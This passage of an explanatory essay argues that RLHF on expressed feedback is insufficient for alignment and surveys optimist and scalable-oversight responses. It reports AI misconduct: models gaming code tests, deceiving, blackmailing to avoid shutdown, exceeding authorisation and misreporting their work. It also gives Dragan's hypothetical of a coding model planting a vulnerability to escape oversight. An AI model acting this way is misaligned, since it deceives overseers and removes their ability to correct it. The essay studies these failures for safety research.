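# Why aligning AI to expressed feedback is not sufficient: changing values, greedy optimisation and compounding errors

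## What it means to align an AI to expressed feedback

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want or need. For language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this effort relies on expressed feedback, meaning what people say or signal about an AI's output, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, or a thumbs up or down. The standard way to train on this feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate an output, and then train the AI to score well on it.

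People prefer AI systems trained on feedback to the same systems before that training. Few researchers dispute this, but there is disagreement about whether the training is enough. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, accept that feedback has improved language models but still call RLHF "deeply insufficient" as a route to safe and ethical AI. On this view, honest raters and competent developers could follow the method correctly and still produce a system that serves people badly.

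### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already produce text and, usually, answer questions. People then compare its outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers tend to ask for comparisons because people compare answers more consistently than they assign absolute scores.

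Next, the developers fit the reward model to those choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two answers' reward scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives to answer A, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

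Only differences in score matter in this formula. Adding a hundred points to every answer's score changes nothing, so the scale has no zero and no mark above which an answer counts as acceptable. The usual way of fitting the formula also treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters prefer A, A gets a modestly higher score, whatever reasons the other 40% had. Raters often disagree; the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

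The last step trains the policy, which is the AI's rule for choosing an output in each situation. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People no longer take part. For InstructGPT this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Left to chase the score alone, a language model often ends up writing nonsense that the reward model happens to rate highly, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report. Developers therefore put a price on moving away from the starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

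E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the policy, π₀ for the starting model, and y for an answer that the policy writes to prompt x. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of such answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved: take the logarithm of how much more likely π makes an answer than π₀ did, and average that over the answers π gives. It is zero when the two behave identically. The number β sets how cheap it is to move. A large β makes the penalty small, so β can be read as optimisation pressure, or how far training pushes the policy towards high reward and away from its start. (Many texts, including the InstructGPT paper, place β in front of the KL term instead. There a larger β means less pressure.)

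The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β·r(x, y)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives a frank answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. The flattering answer then appears 23% of the time with β at 1, 69% with β at 3, and 94% with β at 5. Raising β can therefore turn a slight bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour.

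*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that in the usual set-up, one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode. The horizon, meaning the number of steps ahead that count towards the reward, is therefore one. Developers can use a longer horizon to model a long conversation, but the basic recipe doesn't include this. If an answer leads someone to do something foolish a week later, that consequence affects the training only if a rater foresaw it.

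### Ratings, wants, reflection and welfare

A man who drank heavily for years stopped three weeks ago. On Friday evening he tells a chat assistant that his friends are at a bar and asks whether one beer would really hurt.

His ratings depend on which replies he likes. He would probably give a thumbs up to a warm message that praises his three weeks and assures him that one beer cannot undo them. What he wants now is an evening with the beer and the company. Ratings and wants often agree, but they can differ. He might give a thumbs up to a kind, well-written refusal but not to a curt "go ahead".

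His reflective endorsement is what he would approve of after learning the facts and thinking it over. By Sunday morning, knowing more about relapse, he might be grateful for a reply telling him to stay at home and ring his sister, even though he would have marked it down on Friday. What is good for him may differ from what he would endorse on reflection. Knowing the risk, he might also endorse advice to spend the weekend looking after a brother who still drinks, because his brother matters more to him than his own recovery. Following that advice could still be bad for him. Some philosophers define a person's good as what that person would want for themselves if fully informed, which narrows the difference between endorsement and good but may not eliminate it.

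RLHF collects ratings and has to infer or assume everything else. Casper and colleagues trace the assumption that ratings reveal people's goals to revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer goals from behaviour. They point out that a reward model learns human approval rather than human benefit. A research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, similarly notes that what people do may not reflect what they desire. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that equating values with preferences dominates the theory and practice of alignment, not only in RLHF. Sometimes this view is explicit, and sometimes it is an unstated assumption behind words like "reward" and "utility".

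Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they often had to guess what the writer meant. Their instructions also changed what their ratings measured. While collecting training data, the team told them to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

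### The argument

The case against relying on expressed feedback can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Feedback underdetermines values. People with different values can give the same feedback, so even a very large amount of it need not single out what they value.
2. Values change, and an AI that talks with people can influence how they change.
3. Training rewards results that score well, including results that the AI reaches by means raters do not see or at costs they do not count.
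4. Errors can compound, either from one step of a task to the next or from one round of training to the next.
5. Therefore training on expressed feedback is not sufficient to align an AI, even when the training is well meant and well run.

A small example from Casper and colleagues shows how comparisons can mislead even when raters are honest. Raters always recognise that answers of type A are worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise score them at 0. A therefore wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 0.4 points ahead, even though the raters' own scores average 4 for B and 1 for A. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

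*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean et al., 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that feedback learning methods often assume that preferences are stable, universal and objective. If preferences change, feedback data can become outdated. A system rewarded for someone's reactions may also have an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring policy is one that changes the preferences of the person giving feedback. The fact that preferences can change does not show how strong this incentive is when a system is trained on one reply at a time.

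Casper and colleagues illustrate the premise about results with an earlier experiment in which raters watched flat images of a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in the raters' line of sight to the object, where it looked as if it was grasping, and was rewarded. This pattern is sometimes called "greedy consequentialism", which means choosing whatever scores best on the results that get rated, over the period that gets rated, with no weight on means or later costs. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. "Consequentialism" alone has a settled use in alignment writing. Arbital, an online reference work on the subject, applies it to any system that predicts the outcomes of its options, ranks those outcomes and picks the option that leads to the best one. Greedy training can produce a language model that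 does none of this internally, so the label fits how training selects among behaviours, but the trained model may not plan in the same way.

The evidence on whether errors compound is mixed. Casper and colleagues warn that when developers gather new feedback on the current policy's outputs, mistakes can build up and become hard to correct, because features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and features that it underrates disappear. Yet *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose experiments launched modern RLHF, concluded that preventing errors requires people to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. In some runs, an agent trained to play the video game Pong using only comparisons from the beginning of training learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys.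 It is well supported that errors can compound, but showing that they will would take more evidence.

The conclusion does not depend equally on all the premises. If ratings systematically favour flattery over truth, training on them is not enough to produce honesty, even if nobody's values change. Compounding errors mostly affect how severe the failure becomes.

### Sufficient for what?

Whether feedback training is sufficient depends on the goal, and people who disagree about RLHF often have different goals in mind. If the goal is a chat assistant that most users find more helpful, feedback training has met it. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things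 up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. A user of such an assistant also reads each reply before acting on it and can ignore a bad one. This gives the man at the bar some protection, though less than other users, because he is looking for permission.

An agent working alone for days may take hundreds of actions that no one reads, each building on the last. The person who rates its work sees only the finished software or report, so a good rating is little evidence of how the agent got there. In the safety documentation for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is most concerned about systems that combine heavy use by people who rely on them, wide access to sensitive assets, and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. A misaligned action under those conditions could be irreversible. Anthropic considers this threat relevant to Opus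 5 but judges that the model does not raise the risk above its earlier assessment. Aligning such an agent to expressed feedback would be sufficient only if it also ensured good conduct where no rater will ever observe it, which is a much higher bar than producing the answers people prefer.

### From 2017 to 2026

Researchers had trained software agents on human scores before 2017, but mostly in simple settings. Christiano and colleagues made the approach practical for deep reinforcement learning. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward function on these choices and used it to train the agent, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Feedback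 is appealing in such cases because people can recognise a backflip, even though it is hard to write a reward for one by hand.

OpenAI and other laboratories began applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models in 2019. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in nearly the same way, made RLHF famous at the end of that year. A 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues classifies the known problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. It also separates tractable problems, which better methods could address within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which RLHF cannot fully overcome without becoming a different method. Careless mistakes by tired raters count as tractable. The fundamental problems include raters who cannot judge difficult work, raters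 whom a model can mislead, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with a single reward function.

The survey classes two of the problems above as fundamental. One is the difficulty of capturing one person's shifting, context-dependent values in a reward function, and the other is reward hacking, which is scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. The survey classes the build-up of errors between reward model and policy as tractable, though it describes the distinction between fundamental and tractable as soft. The distinction depends a good deal on definitions. For example, if raters check difficult work with the help of an AI assistant, one developer may call that improved RLHF and another may call it something new.

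Training in 2026 draws on more than human ratings. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process, largely responsible for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Much of the newer effort goes into automatically checked rewards, where a program confirms the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, at about a tenth of the cost by one estimate that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite. Developers also write down principles for the model to follow. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 towards the values in a published constitution, though crowd workers still contribute by selecting the responses they prefer. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used AI to turn a constitution into a scoring rubric, to grade responses, and to state preferences guided by the constitution.

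These additions change where the errors come from. Flattery does not affect an automatic check, and when the check rewards the wrong thing, Shapira and colleagues would attribute the error to a badly specified test rather than to raters' tastes. The AI still learns to do whatever passes the test. No program can check the reply to a man three weeks sober who asks about having one beer. For questions like his, the training signal still comes from a person's judgement of the answer, or from a model that stands in for that judgement.

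## The view that good feedback training is enough

The man who asks about one beer looks like a hard case for feedback training, because his thumbs up would train the model to give the wrong kind of reply. Optimists about the method answer that the model doesn't need to learn from him what relapse is or why his sister would worry, because the text it was trained on already covers both. They think feedback only has to select, from everything the model could write, the kind of reply that a decent and well-informed person would give.

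Optimists add that developers can find and train away the faults that matter, and that an assistant with some faults left can still be safe if people can correct it. Few of them say the work is finished. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the view, and it claims only that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper that launched modern RLHF and now works on alignment at Anthropic.

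### Selecting what the model already knows

Before a language model receives any feedback, developers pretrain it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To predict how an advice columnist will answer a letter, or which character in a novel readers will despise, the model needs some representation of what people approve of. On this account, GPT-3 had already learned what kindness and honesty are, and the 40 or so contractors who helped train InstructGPT selected the manner of a helpful assistant from the many it could already imitate.

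The mathematics of RLHF gives this idea some support. Ideal training only reweights the pretrained model's answers, so those it would almost never write stay rare unless the reward strongly favours them. Suppose the pretrained model gives a bizarre answer with probability one in a billion and an ordinary one with probability one in two. Under light optimisation pressure (β = 1), the bizarre answer needs a reward about 20 points higher to become equally likely, which implies that raters would choose the ordinary one only about once in half a billion comparisons. Under heavier pressure (β = 5), it needs a lead of only 4 points, which corresponds to raters preferring it 98% of the time. A human-like starting point therefore protects well against alien behaviour under light pressure, but less well under heavy pressure. It does little to prevent flattery, which pretrained models already write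 fluently.

Optimists also point out that an older worry is now much weaker. Before language models, many writers on AI risk assumed that somebody would have to specify human values for a machine, and that any specification would leave out something important. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan (2024) recalls doubting, nine or ten years earlier, that a robot told to clean a room could work out that it should leave a beautifully built house of cards alone. She says Google's model Gemini can work this out.

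In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued from this change that one large part of the alignment problem, specifying the target, had turned out easier than expected. Earlier writers had thought it would be very hard to produce a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does. By 2023, anyone could get a fair approximation by describing an outcome to GPT-4 and asking whether it was good. Barnett concluded that people who had stressed the difficulty of specifying the target should become more hopeful, though he did not infer that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes.

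The writers he criticised replied that their doubt had always been about whether anyone could make an advanced AI adopt human values, not whether it would understand them. This reply does not refute Barnett's narrower claim. If engineers can use one model to judge outcomes sensibly, they can train another model on those judgements, whatever the first model's own values are. How much that helps depends on whether the judgements stay sensible when a capable system searches for outcomes that score well.

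### Finding faults and training them away

Leike was less confident in early 2025. Developers were then scaling up reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests that were meant to check its code. OpenAI's o1 often deceived in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. Most models of that period would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried memo to colleagues, which he later said had not held up well.

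Automated auditing did much to change his mind. An AI auditor receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the Claude models from that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5.

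Anthropic's researchers used fairly simple remedies for agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own turns against the people it works for. They added some example conversations, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and, as of January 2026, had stayed there.

A model could also score well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers found a training dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect it was being tested, and removed it. The final model was less suspicious and less misaligned, whereas one would expect more misalignment if its good behaviour had been mostly an act for tests. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, and limits the conclusion to Anthropic's own models. He also calls auditing a very imperfect measure.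 A near-zero rate of misconduct in one family of scenarios doesn't rule out misconduct elsewhere. In July 2026 a later model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives stronger evidence that training can reduce known faults. Chen and colleagues set AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them against the facts) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving general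 ability. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained for, to audits over many turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and the best of the agents' methods beat theirs.

The carry-over matters most for the optimists' argument, since a fix that worked only on its own test would suggest that the model had learned the test. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose them so that they could judge each fix by an objective score rather than by fallible human judgement. Their result doesn't show how well the approach would work on a failure that nobody has described yet.

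Leike notes that if simple interventions like these can make a model behave well, they can also make it behave badly. He thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as clever. Because such a model responds so readily to training, mistakes in that training will affect it too.

### Good enough to correct

Leike wants to build a model that does alignment research about as well as people do, and that people can trust with the job. The model would then take over the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, which he does not propose to solve with today's methods. Human researchers could still read and understand its work, because alignment is their field. He reports that by early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts.

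Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a bolder version of the optimistic case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". A critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, gives their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI as 1%. Developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network and run any number of controlled experiments on copies of the same model, which no employer can do with an employee. Belrose, speaking only for herself, added that the arguments apply to a wide range of AI systems, including ones quite unlike today's language models.

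Another critical reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that having a network's numbers is different from understanding them, and that after a fatal mistake nobody would be left to give negative feedback and retrain the AI. Correction also takes time, which a "sharp left turn" may not allow. In this feared scenario, an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new domains but its good behaviour does not. Pope's essay disputing that scenario's premises won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of him. Leike also expects the move to automated researchers to be a series of small improvements, so that safeguards can develop alongside the models, but there is much less reason for reassurance if he is wrong about the pace.

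Some researchers agree with the optimists about current models but not about future ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026 a colleague resigned, saying that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that the colleague was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, takes a similar position in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than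 even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

The main objection to the optimists applies even if models know a great deal about human values. When Dragan explains her worries to people outside the field, they often ask how a model could be clever enough to carry out an elaborate scheme yet too stupid to see that nobody wants it. She answers that the model would probably know that people disapprove, "but that's not the optimization target we give it".

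Her example is a coding model that earns reward when engineers deploy the changes it writes. Some changes contain subtle faults that reviewers miss, so the reward model ends up measuring whether code gets deployed, not whether it does what people want. Later the company lets the model run experiments without anyone reading every change. The model can now score highest by planting a vulnerability that will let it deploy code without oversight. It need not misunderstand the engineers to do this. Understanding them makes matters worse, because a model that sincerely thought people wanted endless deployed code would have no reason to hide what it was doing, and the engineers would stop it.

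The story is hypothetical, and Dragan says that the largest risks also depend on the model being able to pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike its training. Without that ability, she thinks, "we're okay".

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the most pessimistic group in the field, expect the condition to hold. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals. A common argument for this is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. False beliefs cause bad predictions about many things, so training on almost any task tends to correct them. But a model that had an odd goal, and understood that good behaviour earns reward, could score as well in training as a model that cared about people.

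Optimists reply that training penalises whatever developers choose to penalise. If half of the training examples test conduct, training penalises cruelty as much as bad arithmetic. The corrections become finer as the model improves, so once it has learned not to lie, feedback can teach it the rare cases in which a lie would protect someone. This is a good answer where graders can see the conduct, but it does not settle what happens when two different motives produce the same conduct throughout training and different conduct only afterwards.

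Since the model has learned what people want, developers might ask it and train on the answer. Dragan finds this idea promising but showed why it was not ready in 2024. She described a situation in which making people's lives better would be hard and costly, and asked a model whether it would instead do something that merely made them think they were happy. When she asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, the model answered no, because the happiness would be fake. When she asked only for a yes or no, it answered yes. A training target built from such answers would depend on how the question was phrased.

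Models have since improved on broader measures. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, describes more capable models as also more aligned on several of these measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. It adds that the gains are too small for the higher stakes, and that robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail remains unsolved. The audits that Leike describes and the checks by Chen and colleagues also test whether models behave well across varied situations, which is more demanding than a single question. They do not count how often a model reverses a moral judgement when the wording changes, so they give only indirect evidence that this weakness has shrunk.

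Developers have put a version of this idea into practice by having an AI grade answers against a written constitution. The grader's knowledge of what people value then becomes part of the training target, which is what Dragan said was missing. This is probably the optimists' best reply to her, though it also moves the weakness she found into the grader. Asking the grader the same question in several ways and averaging the results would reduce random reversals, but it would not remove an error that goes in the same direction with every wording.

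### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Leike's audits suggested that each new model would be better behaved than the last, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped its plan to bring the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in telling users about the work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of these behaviours, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

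An optimist can fairly count this as a success for testing. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, but only after releasing it. This time the company found the fault before release and abandoned its planned release because of it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The episode is still a problem for the idea that developers can manage these faults as they scale up training. Going beyond instructions and misreporting one's own work are long-known faults, yet they got worse in a newer model from a leading laboratory. They also weaken human correction the most, because a person given a false account of what an agent did doesn't know what to correct. Jain's statement did not identify a cause, so the case cannot show whether human ratings, automatic checks or something else in training was responsible.

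Finding faults also depends on being able to monitor the model. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release that September, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that thought it could reliably fix problems after training would have less reason to ask for this.

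### What the view predicts

If pretrained models already represent human values, it matters less that feedback is consistent with more than one set of values. A modest amount of feedback on some situations should improve the model's behaviour in situations that nobody rated. The carry-over that Chen and colleagues found fits this prediction for faults that benchmarks measure. Repairs that regularly failed outside the training situations would count against it.

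Optimists have written less about changing values, and Leike's post does not discuss them. The natural extension of their view is that a model trained on text from many periods and cultures can represent how people change their minds, and that fresh feedback will keep it up to date. On this view, auditors should also be able to catch an AI that starts to shift its users' preferences, as they would any other fault. Such a shift would be harder to catch than a lie, because users whose tastes have moved towards the AI's answers will tend to rate those answers well.

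Proponents of this view accept that heavier reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, will keep producing new cases of reward hacking and deception. They predict that interventions that take fairly little effort will keep removing these behaviours, so that audit results improve from one generation to the next even as optimisation pressure rises. The 2025 record fits that prediction well. GPT-6.1 Astra fits only a weaker version, in which some models get worse and testing catches them before release.

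Optimists expect errors to shrink over successive rounds, because a roughly aligned model can help people check and train the next one. Leike's argument for this depends on researchers being able to read and understand what the model does. He says that many current methods won't work in the same way for models whose work people can no longer follow, and that nobody has solved this problem yet.

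## The view that feedback should be improved, not replaced

Another group of researchers expects ordinary ratings to fail once people can no longer follow a model's work, and wants to improve human judgements before anyone trains a model on them. Their approach, usually called scalable oversight, uses methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Several of these researchers helped invent RLHF, which they saw from the start as a base for stronger methods.

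### Why safety researchers built RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model could behave well until it had the chance to do something nobody could correct in time.

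He had stronger methods in mind, but they also train a model on expensive human judgements, so nobody could test them until the basic method worked. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic method was impractical. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it by having models debate each other.

Safety researchers also argued that without human feedback, laboratories might have trained models only on automatic rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and waited for them to become clever enough to be helpful. Human feedback also provided a realistic baseline for judging more elaborate methods. Many of these researchers believed that human feedback alone would probably end in AI systems taking control. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, distinguishes "vanilla" RLHF, which he says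 is not enough for alignment, from RLHF in a broad sense, which he says may be a useful building block.

Some critics objected that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad but leaves bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or train a model under a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. Similarly, in tests of debate, a poorly informed judge decides and researchers who know the right answer count the judge's mistakes.

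Supporters and critics differ mainly over how much optimisation pressure a reward can take before the results go wrong. RLHF's learned rewards withstand more than earlier reward functions did, and supporters expect better feedback to produce rewards that withstand even more. They disagree with critics about whether this improvement will be enough to automate most alignment research. Christiano thinks almost all the arguments against the approach apply only to AI above human ability, and that nobody knows how far above.

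### AI critics

The simplest addition to RLHF is an AI critic. One model writes an answer, and a second model, or another copy of the first, lists what is wrong with it and where. The rater checks the listed faults before rating the answer. Developers train the reward model on these ratings, and the rest of RLHF stays the same. A rater with an hour to review 2,000 lines of code may never notice that the login page accepts an empty password. If a critic points to the faulty line, the rater can test the claim in a minute.

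Critiques let a rater tell apart two answers that looked equally good, so feedback leaves less undetermined. They can also expose a bad method behind a good-looking result. But they don't address changing values, and a rater who enjoys flattery may read an accurate critique of a flattering answer and still give it the same mark.

People may also have less to add as the AI improves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking facts in AI-written sentences, a task at which an AI rater was already more accurate overall than a typical person. The study used the AI rater's confidence to select sentences where human help might still be useful, and compared ten forms of AI assistance on them. This was a deliberately hard setting, since an earlier review had found that people struggle to improve on an AI that already performs better than they do.

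### Debate between two models

A critic can exaggerate if nobody answers it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposing answers to a question and attack each other's arguments over several rounds. A less knowledgeable judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. If a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, honesty should be the better strategy. The judge only has to see which side's argument fails, without solving the problem.

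Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements from a pair, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read one debate and chose again.

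Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one statement and the participant could question it. Accuracy there barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy on it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the benefit transfers.

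Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The researchers assigned each consultant a side, so half argued for a falsehood. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that a consultant does artificially badly when it has to defend an answer it would not endorse. A chat assistant usually argues for an answer it chose itself, and on most questions people ask, that answer is right more than half the time.

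A judge who is right 57.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, is still a poor source of training data. Whether more judges would help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each judge had an independent 57.6% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 94% of the time. But if most judges believed the same false argument on the same questions, the majority would be wrong on those questions.

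Carro and colleagues tested small panels and got their best human result by weighting people's votes, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When similar judges discussed their answers, those who began in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In diverse panels, incorrect minorities switched to the right answer more often than correct minorities gave it up.

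Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do most of the judging. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. None of the panel methods significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy as a group.

Other researchers have begun to train models through debate, which is a harder test than asking models that are already trained to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training produces less reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They also report that, in a separate experiment, a weaker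 AI judge helped debaters become more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Debate helps most where one answer is correct and the weaker side's mistakes can be shown. On such questions, it settles some of what feedback leaves open, and an opponent has a reason to point out hidden drawbacks. But it doesn't give the judge new values to judge by. Two models could agree on every fact about relapse, and the judge would still have to decide how much a man's evening with friends matters. Training also rewards whichever model convinces the judge, so debate may produce more persuasive models, which would be better at changing what people want.

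### Smaller tasks and visible steps

When a task is too large for anyone to check, developers can split it into smaller parts. OpenAI researchers tried this on whole books. A rater who hasn't read a novel can't easily tell whether a summary of it is fair, but can compare a few pages with a summary of those pages. The model summarises short passages, then combines and shortens the summaries until one remains, and people check the pieces along the way. At least one alignment researcher who read the results found the summaries only okay, but the method let people train a model on a task they could not have judged as a whole.

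Task decomposition addresses compounding errors, since someone can catch a bad summary of chapter 3 before it distorts the summary of the book. It also leaves less undetermined by feedback, as long as the parts contain everything that matters, but sometimes they don't. Each chapter summary can be fair while the book summary misses an irony that only appears when a reader compares the first chapter with the last. A bad choice of how to divide the task can also hide a problem from everyone who checks a part.

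Step-by-step rating applies a similar idea to work that isn't divided into parts. If a model makes two sign errors that cancel out, a rater who checks only the final answer will give full marks and make both errors more likely next time, whereas a rater who marks every line would catch them. When an agent fails after 200 actions, rating each action might show which one caused the failure, which a single bad mark for the whole attempt doesn't.

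Such ratings directly address the problem of rewarding results regardless of how the model achieves them, and they can stop an early error from spreading. They also take far more human time. A rater may mark down a correct but unfamiliar step, or reward a sensible-looking one that makes no progress. Developers can also reward each step only for an overseer's approval, with no credit for later results, but that changes what the model is trained to pursue as well as how raters examine its work.

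The method also depends on seeing the model's reasoning steps. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model reasons more internally, even perfect ratings of the written steps cover less of how it reached the result.

### Rating after the consequences

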